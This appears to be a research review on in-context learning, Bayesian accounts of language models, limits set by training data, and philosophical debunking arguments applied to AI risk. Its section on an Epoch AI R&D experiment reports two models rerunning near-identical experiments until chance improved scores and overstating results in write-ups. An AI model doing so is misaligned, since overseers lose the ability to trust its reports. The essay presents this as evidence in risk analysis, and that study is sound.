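The team trained small transformers on GINC and compared this Bayesian law with three formulas not derived from Bayes' rule: a power law, a bounded power law and a logistic curve. When they fitted each formula to a whole curve, all four did about equally well, with average errors between 2.7% and 2.8%. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law did best, with an error of 4.9%, against 6.2% for the power law, 8.1% for the logistic curve and 11.4% for the bounded power law. But this advantage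 depended on how the team had simplified the Bayesian law. A second simplified version had an error of 6.0%, and the full version, which has many more parameters to fit, did worst at 18.2%.

On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the four formulas again did about equally well, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore say that a Bayesian reading is compatible with how language models behave, but don't claim to have proved it. The main advantage of their law is that its parameters have meanings. For the networks trained on GINC, for instance, the fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should be, because the five concepts were equally common in the training data.

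This lets us ask what post-training changes. In the small networks, modest further training on one of the five concepts shifted the priors sharply towards that concept and left the networks' knowledge of the others mostly intact. A second method, which rewards preferred outputs over rejected ones, altered more of that knowledge. The team also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found that post-training had mainly lowered the prior of unwanted behaviour, which the model could still learn from context.

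Post-training changed the model's propensity more than its capability. The evidence is limited because it comes from one pair of models, and the "prior" is a number in a formula that fits no better than its rivals. The researchers also suggest that instruction tuning may have used too little computation to change more, and developers now put much more effort into post-training. Still, if the finding holds more widely, a low rate of bad behaviour in tests with short prompts is only weak evidence of a low rate with long ones.

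The diary example probably exaggerates how easily evidence overcomes a low prior, because it assumes that every example counts in full. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that in real models each further example adds less than the one before. They modelled the logarithm of the odds in favour of a concept as

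log odds = b + γN^(1 − α)

where N is the number of examples, b reflects the prior, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly its effect tapers off. With α = 0 this is the ideal learner of the diary example. Suppose instead that α is 0.5 and that a concept with a prior of 1% becomes the more likely one after 20 examples. Cutting the prior to 0.1% would delay the switch until about the 45th example, so lowering a prior achieves more than the ideal case suggests. The switch itself is still S-shaped. In Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on data that the team hadn't used for fitting, although it described average behaviour better than individual responses.

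### How Bayesian are real models?

An exact Bayesian learner's predictions should not change on average when it reads data it made up itself, which statisticians call the martingale property. Suppose a model has read 50 flips of a coin. A researcher can ask for the probability that flip 51 will be heads, or have the model make up flips 51 to 99 and then ask about flip 100. The made-up flips contain no new information about the coin, so over many repetitions the two answers should agree on average. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran tests of this sort on models including Llama 2 and GPT-4. The property held over short runs of made-up data, but the answers drifted over longer runs, and the team concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

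Their test assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter. That is true of flips of a single coin but not of most text, where recent words usually tell you more about what comes next. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) gave models 100 flips and changed the probability of heads from 75% to 25% halfway through. The models' predictions closely followed a Bayesian calculation that gives slightly less weight to older flips. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) found the same kind of discounting with dice and with continuous quantities that changed over time. A learner who suspects the coin has been swapped should discount old flips, so some apparent violations of Bayes' rule could be sensible updates from an unexpected starting assumption.

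This defence can go too far, because a theory that attributes every deviation to an unusual prior rules out very little. Gupta and colleagues, however, measured the priors separately. Every model they tested favoured heads before seeing any flips, and they attribute most of the deviations to these poor priors. Other errors seem to come from how models update. In the coin-flip tests of *BayesBench* (2026), models usually updated in the right direction, but smaller ones often stayed too close to even odds and larger ones often became far too confident. Models seem to approximate Bayesian inference in simple settings, with errors that differ from model to model.

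Models can also do Bayesian inference explicitly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to state their probabilities for competing hypotheses as experimental results came in. One task was to classify fictional proteins with newly generated names and properties, so that no model could have read about them. Models that answered without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Recent models that reasoned before answering got the posterior exactly right when a formula for it existed, and those that could also run code closely approximated posteriors that have no such formula. Poor stated probabilities are not strong evidence against implicit inference, because a model may weigh evidence well when it predicts the next token and badly when it has to report a percentage.

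### What is computed, and by what

A written calculation, a computer program or the processing behind a single token can therefore produce a Bayesian posterior. Implicit inference explains in-context learning at the computational level, so it doesn't specify which circuit in the network performs the inference.

Predictions alone can't even determine which posterior a model has. Suppose one person is sure that a coin is fair, and another is sure that it has two heads or two tails but has no idea which. Both will give the first flip a 50% chance of being heads. If it lands heads, the first person will still say 50% for the next flip, and the second will say 100%. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, give a mathematical example of the same problem and a partial remedy. They have a model continue a sequence many times, and use the spread of the results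 to estimate its prior and posterior. For a small transformer trained on artificial coin flips, both estimates were close to the correct ones. The method shows more of what the model has inferred, but it too uses only the model's outputs.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of six open models. They gave the models long sequences of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. To predict such a sequence, a language model has to infer which process is producing the letters, as it would infer that a text is a biography, and which hidden state the process is in now, as it would infer that a nationality comes next. The team tested for the second kind of inference. A linear formula could recover the correct probabilities of the hidden states from the model's internal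 activity, with a best fit (R²) between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. When the team overwrote this part of the activity with values for an unrelated set of probabilities, the model's predictions became much worse, so it was evidently using the information.

This is good evidence that models hold something like a posterior and don't just behave as if they did. But it comes from processes that the team chose because the models predicted them well, and it concerns the position within a process more than which process it is. It also shows where the result of the inference is available, but not how the model computes it. The steps might resemble the copying done by induction heads or, on a rival account, a small-scale version of the gradual adjustment used to train networks.

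The circuit a model learns affects its behavior in ways the Bayesian account doesn't predict. When Arora and colleagues trained transformers of different depths on GINC with the same amount of computation, only those with at least three layers learned from examples in the prompt. The ideal solution was the same for all of them, and the two-layer network predicted the text almost as well overall as the deeper ones.

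## Does inference from training data put a ceiling on what a model can do?

If in-context learning only identifies which familiar task a prompt belongs to, a model should fail at unfamiliar tasks however many examples it reads. An analyst could then stop worrying about dangerous tasks that were missing from the training data. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, gave this view an early mathematical form. They treated the training text as a mixture of hidden tasks and proved that a model could pick up any of these from a limited number of examples. They concluded that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". But their proof covers only tasks in the mixture. To find out what happens outside it, researchers have trained small networks on artificial data, where they can control which tasks appear.

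### A threshold in the variety of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used a task that statisticians understand completely. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. The prompt contains up to 16 examples, and each example pairs eight random numbers with a result:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

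The network has to predict y for the next set of numbers. The team drew a fixed number of weight lists, trained a transformer only on those, and tested it on new ones.

They compared the network with two ideal predictors. One uses Bayesian inference over only the training tasks. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that here is equivalent to Bayesian inference over every possible list of weights. For example, suppose each task has a single weight, training included only the weights 1 and 3, and the examples in a prompt follow a weight of 2.5. As examples accumulate, the first predictor's estimate will approach 3, because 3 fits better than 1, while the ridge regression estimate will approach 2.5.

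With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian predictor restricted to those tasks, and it did badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it behaved more like ridge regression. Training for longer on the same tasks revealed a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Longer training made the transformer more like the restricted predictor below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it, even though the restricted predictor would have scored better on the training data. With 2¹⁵ training tasks, the transformer did as well as ridge regression even on tasks halfway between two training tasks.

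Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from what Bayes' rule prescribes for someone who knows the training tasks and considers no others. But ridge regression also follows Bayes' rule, with a broader prior. We can therefore still describe the network as inferring a hidden task without implying that it can only do tasks it has met. However, the new tasks were all of one kind, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a network trained on weighted sums would learn to fit curves. The team also points out that nobody knows how to count the tasks in ordinary text.

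### Two circuits that infer from context

The behaviour of these networks changed, but Raventós and colleagues didn't look for the circuits responsible. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for such circuits in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, using a different task based on Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current one, as in a crude weather model where the chance of rain tomorrow depends only on whether it rains today. They drew a fixed set of random ten-state chains, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from those chains, and then tested the networks on new chains.

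A network can use either how often each state occurs in the sequence or how often one state follows another. It can either rely on stored knowledge of the training chains or work directly from the sequence. The networks passed through the four resulting strategies in distinct phases.

| Phase | What the network uses | How it predicts | On a new chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple generalising | Frequency of each state | Repeats the frequencies | Works crudely |
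| Simple memorising | Frequency of each state | Recognises the chain and recalls its probabilities | Fails |
| Pairwise memorising | Frequency of each pair of neighbours | Recognises the chain and recalls its probabilities | Fails |
| Pairwise generalising | Frequency of each pair of neighbours | Uses the frequencies directly | Works as well as possible |

Training always began with simple generalising. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network then moved to simple memorising and later to pairwise memorising. With more, it switched abruptly to pairwise generalising. Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, it would revert to memorising with enough further training. The team estimates that with more than about 7,000 chains, it would keep generalising indefinitely.

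In the pairwise generalising phase, the network uses an induction head. Suppose the sequence so far is A B C A B D A C A and the network must predict the next state. The first layer stores at each position the state that came just before it, so the B in second place, the B in fifth and the C in eighth are all marked as following A. The second layer compares the current state, A, with these records and finds the three positions that match. It then averages the states at those positions, which gives B a probability of two thirds and C one third. The same steps would work for any chain, because the circuit takes all the probabilities from the sequence itself.

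The pairwise memorising phase depends on a circuit that Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. Its first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a list of numbers. The second layer averages these lists over the whole sequence to produce a summary of the chain, called a task vector. A final component combines the task vector with the current state and outputs the stored probabilities for that chain. When the researchers replaced the task vector from one chain with that from another, the network predicted according to the second chain, though its input was still a sequence from the first. This circuit is the better of the two for familiar chains because recognising a chain takes fewer observations than estimating all its probabilities from scratch.

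The induction head therefore works on unseen chains. The recognition head usually doesn't, but it can if the training chains are varied enough and the task vector is large enough to hold a number for each of the 100 ordered pairs of states. So we can't determine the limits of a network's ability just by finding a task vector inside it.

Knowing the training data is not always enough, either. When the team trained 64 networks on 94 chains from different random starting points, some formed an induction head and the rest never did. The induction head competed with a memorising circuit, and whichever started predicting well first tended to suppress the other. Slowing the induction head's formation roughly doubled the number of chains the network needed to generalise. Helping the memorising circuit, by telling the network which chain it was reading, raised that number about tenfold.

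"It infers the answer from context" fairly describes every one of these networks. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's performance on any task in context is mathematically tied to the set of tasks it was trained on. These experiments are consistent with that, since the variety of the training tasks determined which mechanism formed. But a network that depends on its training tasks in this way can still perform tasks that were not among them.

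Large language models seem to contain mechanisms for both recall and generalisation. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose examples all illustrated one relation between facts, and corrupted prompts whose examples no longer agreed. Copying about 70 of the 4,096 dimensions of the model's internal activity from a good prompt into a corrupted one restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying all the other dimensions restored none of it. This is good evidence for a compact representation of the task, but that representation could belong to a circuit that recalls or to one that generalises.

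### Evidence for a ceiling in large models

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that pre-training statistics constrain in-context learning. The study tested the Pythia family of open base models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and several Llama models. In the main task, the prompt contained a string of random tokens, some unrelated tokens, and then the same string without its last token, which the model had to supply. Models with at least 410 million parameters were right about 99% of the time. They can't have memorised these random strings, so they had learned something general about copying.

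An ideal induction head would copy any token equally well. The real models, at every size, did worse when the strings contained tokens that were rarer in training. In another task, the model read lists of four random words, each list followed by the word from a particular position in it, and had to continue the pattern. The 12-billion-parameter model was right 90% of the time when the answer was the last word, but only 22% of the time when it was the second. A program that followed the rule "take the second word" would not make these errors. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor the execution of a symbolic algorithm.

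They argue that discussions of AI security should take these limits into account, and that more scale is unlikely to remove them. The gap between common and rare tokens did persist across the sizes they tested, but accuracy declined gradually, with no boundary beyond which models fail. Larger models may also need less exposure to a task to learn it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted artificial tasks into pre-training data at controlled frequencies and found that larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones missed. Rare tasks are not the same as rare tokens, but this suggests that scarcity in the training data constrains larger models less.

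A more demanding test of novelty asks a model to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on specialised chips to develop a new post-training technique. Epoch compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by adapting methods it already knew. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their findings in their write-ups.

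This looks like the predicted ceiling, since the models fell back on known methods when they needed a new one. But Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably included the human paper, and they still didn't match its result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and stopped after several failed experiments. If models fall short even when the idea is in their training data, lack of the idea can't be the only obstacle. They also have trouble carrying a research project through. The result may soon be out of date, since Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

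Models also still make mistakes on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. These five models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. They were therefore able to answer the questions but didn't always do so, which is a problem of reliability more than of novelty. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

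### New mathematics

Mathematics offers a clearer test of whether a model can go beyond what people have written, because the proof of a previously unproved theorem can't have been in the training data. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of new results, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had posed to the model. OpenAI lists 63% of the results as full solutions. Only 21% are counterexamples, which a computer might find by searching through cases. Most of the others prove or refute general statements.

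Later that month, the model proved the local smoothing conjecture. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents this proof together with its consequence, the Kakeya conjecture. Roughly, the local smoothing conjecture holds that a wave can't stay extremely focused for long, so at a typical moment it is much less concentrated than at its peak. Mathematicians had proved this in two dimensions in 2019, according to Yang (2026) in *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs*, a Chinese news report. The model proved it in every dimension, with an argument that depends on a newly constructed auxiliary equation. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, followed a day later.

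These proofs refute the strictest version of the ceiling, that a model can only return answers people have already found. A higher ceiling may still exist, since the model left most of the 4,000 problems unsolved. The proofs are also consistent with models extrapolating from their training. Mathematicians often introduce an auxiliary equation to make a hard problem manageable, and the model could have learned that strategy from many papers before using it in a new way. But if extrapolation can produce a proof that specialists had failed to find since 1991, calling an ability "extrapolation" provides little reassurance that it is limited.

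The theory that Bonial and colleagues defend covers text-only models and leaves out tools and agentic systems, so much of this evidence can't count for or against it. The copying experiments by Niu and colleagues are within its scope, as are the text questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, but not the visual questions that caused most of the errors. Epoch's test is outside its scope because the models ran experiments over many steps, so the theory's defenders can't cite the disappointing results in its favour. The mathematical results are harder to classify. The problems and proofs are text, but Leech and colleagues estimate that each of the 372 results took about three hours of computation, and Bonial and colleagues give extra computation as a reason for excluding agentic systems. If the proofs are outside the theory's scope, they don't refute it.

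### How a few parts can do many things

Suppose a model has learned 20 elementary operations and how to connect them one after another. These operations can form 8,000 sequences of three and 64 million sequences of six. Many of these sequences will be useless and some will do the same thing, but the model could still carry out far more procedures than appeared in its training data.

The small experiments show this in simple form. Raventós and colleagues repeated their regression task with 8, 16 and 32 weights. The number of training tasks the network needed to generalise only roughly doubled each time, from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶, although the space of possible tasks grew exponentially with the number of weights. The network evidently didn't need examples from every region of that space.

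Depth can help a network find the right combination. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, studied simplified transformers on tasks arranged like the leaves of a branching tree. A shallow network has to extract everything it needs from the examples at once. A deeper one can use an early layer to work out which main branch the task is on, then extract the information that distinguishes the smaller branches. Ten two-way decisions can pick out one task from 1,024. A model that writes out its reasoning can continue this process for many more steps than it has layers, because each written step becomes part of the context for the next.

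Reliability limits long combinations of steps, because one wrong step can ruin the result. A small improvement in the reliability of each step can therefore let a model complete much longer tasks without learning any new operation. Checking also helps, because when the proof checker Lean rejects a faulty step, the model can try another. This may partly explain why models are further ahead in mathematics than in research without a clear test of success, a contrast that *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) also draws.

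A model that works by recombining what it has learned will fail at a task that requires an operation it never learned and can't build from others. It will also fail if the answer depends on a fact that its training data and prompt give no clue to, such as the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run. Finding that a model works this way is therefore a reason to think it less likely to manage such tasks. It is a much weaker reason to think the model can't write new code for breaking into computers, because an attacker can assemble such code largely from documented techniques and test each part by running it.

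## Does explaining a capacity by simpler parts explain it away?

Break-in code looks less impressive once someone has listed the documented techniques that go into it, and the model that assembled it can seem to have no real ability, only a stock of familiar parts. Philosophers of science use the word "reduction" for explaining one thing in terms of more basic things. After a reduction, scientists sometimes go on believing in the thing they explained and sometimes conclude that it never existed.

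### Temperature and caloric

Explaining temperature by simpler parts did not explain it away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* describes the best-known model of this kind of explanation, which comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. In his model, a theory reduces to a more basic one if its laws follow logically from the more basic theory's laws. The two theories often use different terms, so the derivation may also need bridge principles, which are statements that connect the two vocabularies.

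Take an idealised gas in a sealed can. Mechanics treats it as N molecules that fly about and bounce off the walls. Adding up the force of all the collisions gives

pV = (2/3) · N · E

where p is the pressure, V is the volume and E is the average energy of motion of one molecule. Temperature doesn't appear in this formula. The bridge principle brings it in:

E = (3/2) · k · T

Here T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is a constant. Substituting the second formula into the first gives pV = NkT, the law experimenters had already found with thermometers and pressure gauges. The derivation explains why a sealed can may burst in a fire (hotter molecules hit the walls harder), but it doesn't make the can less likely to burst.

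Philosophers disagree about whether a bridge principle must state that two things are identical or only that they reliably occur together. Most agree that something reduced in this sense still exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if thoughts reduce to brain states and brain states are real, then thoughts are real too.

Caloric was supposed to be a fluid that flowed from hot things into cold ones, as when a cup of coffee cools. The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, notes that this theory had trouble explaining why a hammered nail gets hot even if the hammer is cold. The explanation is easy if heat is the motion of particles, because hammering shakes the nail's particles. Scientists dropped caloric, much as they dropped phlogiston, the substance that was supposed to escape from burning things.

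When physicists abandoned caloric, they gave up a fluid that people had proposed to explain heat. Heat itself remained, and hot coffee still burned people who spilled it. The new theory did change what people should expect, though the change was not always reassuring. If rubbing metal squeezes out a stored fluid, the supply should run low. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon barrel with a blunt tool produced heat for as long as his horses kept turning the machine. Anyone who now explained heat as motion instead of caloric had reason to expect more heat from that barrel than before.

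If someone said a secret plan was behind an email that a model wrote in a manager's style, the plan would be like caloric, the fluid once used to explain heat. Evidence that the model was only continuing a pattern is a good reason to stop believing in the plan and any predictions that depended on it, but not to ignore the email.

### Capacities made of simpler capacities

A capacity is a different sort of thing from a temperature, and explaining a capacity usually takes more than a single law. In *Functional analysis* (1975), Cummins described how scientists explain a capacity by dividing it into simpler capacities and showing that exercising these in an organised way amounts to exercising the whole. An assembly line can produce a car because each station does one small job and the jobs happen in the right order. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following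 a recipe, because none of the instructions takes special skill. The recipe explains how the beginner managed it, but that explanation doesn't change the fact that they baked a cake.

Cummins also argued that this sort of explanation is more interesting when the parts are less sophisticated than the whole and less like it, and when their organisation is more complex. These features go together, because the cruder the parts are, the more the capacity depends on how they are organised. Explaining the noise of the circulatory system by the noises of its parts is uninteresting, because the parts do much the same thing as the whole. Explaining how a device that stores ones and zeros can solve logic problems is very interesting.

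The remark "it's just multiplication and addition" is true of every language model, but it describes only the parts. Their organisation lies in the values of billions of weights, and nobody has a short description of those. If a sophisticated capacity is built from very simple parts, we should therefore expect their arrangement to be complicated.

Dennett (1978), in *Brainstorms*, argued that an explanation of intelligence is unfinished if it still relies on something intelligent, so its most basic parts must be unintelligent. Suppose we ask the designer of a chess program how it knew to move its knight, and he replies that it recognised that the opponent couldn't counterattack without losing a rook. His reply may help us predict the next move, but it doesn't explain how a machine could recognise anything.

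The designer can start with intelligent-sounding parts as long as he then breaks them down. He might imagine little people inside the program, one who evaluates and one who remembers, and then divide each one's job among several less clever little people. He can stop when the jobs are as simple as picking the larger of two numbers, since a machine can do that. Thirty years later, in *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) still thought this approach was basically right, but he regretted having compared the parts of a brain to an orderly committee. He had come to think that neurons compete for energy and influence, though they are no more conscious than yeast.

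If every real capacity rests on unintelligent parts, then finding such parts under a language model's capacity can't show that the capacity is unreal, because a researcher would find them whether it was real or not. With a computer program, she doesn't even need Dennett's argument to expect them, because she already knows that the program runs on arithmetic.

A programmer can explain how a computer does something without explaining it away. Dennett showed this by extending an old argument that a computer can't really think because all it can do is arithmetic. By the same reasoning, it can't really multiply, because it only adds very fast, and it can't really add, because it only opens and closes switches. It would not really control the switches either, because electric currents push it around. The argument implies that computers can't do anything interesting, yet they make out paychecks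 and beat people at chess.

Both philosophers illustrate the opposite mistake with a joke from Molière, in which a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-producing power. Saying that a model pulled off a scam because it has "a capability for deception" is the same mistake. The phrase may fairly describe what the model can do, but it doesn't explain how the model does it or where it would fail. That is a good reason to look for an ordinary mechanism.

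### The wasp and the horse

Some explanations do show that an ability is less than it seemed, and Dennett gives an example. A *Sphex* wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. This looks like forethought until somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, because she then drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. One experimenter got a wasp to repeat this forty times. Not all of these wasps are so persistent, however. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who described the experiment in the nineteenth century, also found some that soon stopped repeating the inspection.

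In Dennett's view, the explanation shows that the wasp isn't clever because it is so simple. If someone explained a pigeon's trick with hundreds of pages on complex inner mechanisms, we would conclude that the pigeon was pretty smart. Simplicity is a useful clue, but it isn't enough to discredit an ability. The induction heads that Gibson and colleagues found in their two-layer networks are also simple, yet they worked on sequences from any chain, including new ones. The wasp lost her reputation for cleverness because she didn't adjust when the situation changed. A simple mechanism often implies that kind of rigidity, but when it doesn't, its simplicity doesn't diminish the ability.

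The most famous unmasking is that of Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Berlin at the start of the twentieth century by Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. He often answered strangers correctly when von Osten was absent, and a commission of experts found no sign of a trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then considered a more ordinary possibility, that Hans was responding to the people around him.

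Both accounts fit every performance the public had seen, but they predicted different results when the questioner didn't know the answer. A horse that could add would still succeed, while a horse that watched people would fail. In one test, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans failed this and similar tests, and he also did badly when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst eventually found the cue. People unknowingly leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened a little when it reached the right number of taps. By making these movements deliberately, Pfungst could start and stop the tapping without asking a question.

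The ordinary explanation showed that Hans could not do arithmetic, without requiring any study of the horse's internal workings. It succeeded because it predicted that Hans would fail where a horse that could do arithmetic would not, and Hans did fail. If Pfungst had said only that horses run on nerves and muscles, he would have been right but would have learned nothing about whether Hans could add.

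Pfungst's investigation also revealed that Hans could read movements so small that crowds of spectators had missed them, an ability nobody had suspected. Explaining his answers did not change what he could do in his usual yard, where he would still have answered correctly as long as somebody present knew the answer. The findings therefore gave no reason to expect more wrong answers at those performances, unless the questioner didn't know the answers.

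### Morgan's canon and the killjoys

Animal psychologists already had a rule that favoured Pfungst's kind of explanation. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan advised them not to credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for what it did, a rule that became known as Morgan's canon. His terrier, Tony, could let himself out of the garden by putting his head under the latch of the gate and lifting it. Morgan had seen him push his head through the railings in one place after another until he happened to raise the latch, and had then watched him get quicker at it over several weeks. A visitor who saw only the end result might have thought that the dog understood latches.

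Knowing how Tony learned to open the latch wouldn't have helped to keep him in the garden. If the worry is traffic on the road outside, his opening this gate is equally dangerous whether he learned by trial and error or by insight. The difference matters to an owner who is about to change the latch, because this history suggests that Tony would be slower to open a new kind than a dog that understood the old one.

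The canon is a rule for what to assume while the evidence is unclear. Its critics object that animals' minds need not be simple, and that researchers can settle such a case only by developing both explanations until they predict different behaviour. Using the canon to judge danger is also a problem because Morgan meant it to prevent researchers from crediting animals with too much. A psychologist who credits an animal with too little can correct the mistake in a later paper, but someone responsible for a dangerous system may learn of the same mistake through an accident.

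People who offer these low-level explanations have a reputation as killjoys. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth objected to this in a 2010 article, which Improbable Research's *Consternation about cleverness of humans & others* (2013) quotes. She pointed out that biology has many awe-inspiring examples of complexity arising from simplicity, such as insect societies that organise themselves. She defines cognition as any mechanism by which animals take in, process, store and act on information, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* adopts her definition. By that definition, an animal that learns by association is using cognition.

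Halina, in *Kinds of Intelligence*, likewise argues against a standard view that associative learning is a mechanism of unintelligent behaviour. AlphaGo, which defeated one of the world's best Go players in 2016, gives some support to her argument. It got much of its strength from reinforcement learning, in which choices that lead to reward become more likely, and Tony learned to open the gate in a similar way. A killjoy account of how a system learns may therefore be correct and still place no useful limit on how good the system can become.

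### Two ways to debunk a language model

The dispute about clever animals closely resembles the dispute about whether language models have minds. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two common strategies for denying that the models have minds and argues that neither settles the matter.

They call the first the robustness strategy. It assumes that a model with a cognitive ability should succeed at any task for which that ability is enough. If the model fails at one of them, the ability becomes a worse explanation of its successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it. A tutor reasons this way when a student gets full marks on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but does no better than guessing on everyone else's. Pfungst's argument about Hans has the same form.

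Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning but warn that a failure may have some other cause. Language models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", perhaps because they receive the word as tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models have given this answer even to a version in which the mother has died. Many people make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They answer two, although they know that it was Noah.

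A single failure is therefore weak evidence, but a broad pattern of failure is much stronger. It can also be hard to say which tasks are new enough to count. Changing the names in a story from the training data hardly makes it new, but nobody has a precise measure of how much has to change.

The second strategy is etiological, meaning that it appeals to causes. Its proponents argue that the evidence for a mental ability disappears once we consider how developers trained the model or how it produces its output. In one version, the mental explanation is unnecessary. If a model says that it is in pain, the many human reports of pain in its training text can explain this, so we needn't suppose that it feels anything. In another version, the model's history rules out the mental explanation. For example, some critics of language models have argued that a model can't understand text because its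 training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

For the claim that the mental explanation is superfluous, Grzankowski and colleagues propose two tests:

- **Competition:** accepting the debunking explanation requires us to reject the mental one.
- **Better explanation:** the debunking explanation is the better of the two.

"It only predicts the next token" usually fails the first test. Predicting the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a reasoning task, so the model could be both predicting and reasoning. We don't normally think that explaining someone's behavior by her neurons competes with explaining it by her reasons, and a debunker would have to say why models are different. Reports of pain are a better case for the debunker, and the authors agree that text prediction and actual pain are plausibly competing explanations there.

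Those who deny that language models have mental states usually appeal to simplicity, since their explanation does without such states. But simplicity should decide between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that "matrix multiplication" and "next-token prediction" account for any output after the fact but predict none in advance. The claim that a model can keep track of what other people believe, by contrast, predicts that the model will cope with new stories about people who have been misled. Defenders of the simpler explanation may reply that it also makes a prediction, that the model will fail when someone alters the story. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this prediction depends on a further claim, that the model is matching surface patterns, and that next-token training does not imply that claim.

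This goes a little too far. The letter-counting result that Ku and colleagues report comes from *Embers of Autoregression*. In that paper, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned from what developers train models to do and correctly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse when the right answer was an unlikely string. An explanation in terms of training can therefore be informative if someone works out what follows from it. Still, the tests identify what is missing from many dismissals of language models. Pfungst named a cue that Hans relied on and said what would happen without it, whereas these dismissals only say what kind of system the model is.

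### From minds to harm

Risk estimates mostly concern capacities that can be established without any claim about minds. If a model writes break-in code that works, it has that capacity whether or not it understands anything. Some debunking arguments are therefore irrelevant to these estimates, including the argument that a model has the wrong history for understanding. History matters to some properties, such as whether a perfect copy of a banknote is counterfeit, but not to others, such as whether a perfect copy of a key opens a door or whether code works.

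The competition test becomes harder for the debunker to pass. An explanation competes with a claimed capacity only if it implies that the model will fail under some conditions in which the capacity would let it succeed. "It learned the technique from published examples" therefore doesn't compete with "it can break into this server". "It only recognises flaws that were in its training data" does conflict with the claim that the model can find new flaws, because it implies that the model will miss them. The second test then depends almost entirely on which account predicts better, because an analyst who wants to know what the model will do next has little use for an explanation whose only advantage is that it mentions fewer things.

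The robustness strategy carries over best, but a model that often fails can still be dangerous. In a debate about understanding, a model that succeeds one time in five looks like a lucky guesser, but an attacker who can check the results will try again. If the attempts are independent, ten of them give about an 89% chance of at least one success. Unreliability offers more protection when the attacker can't tell a good answer from a bad one or gets only one attempt.

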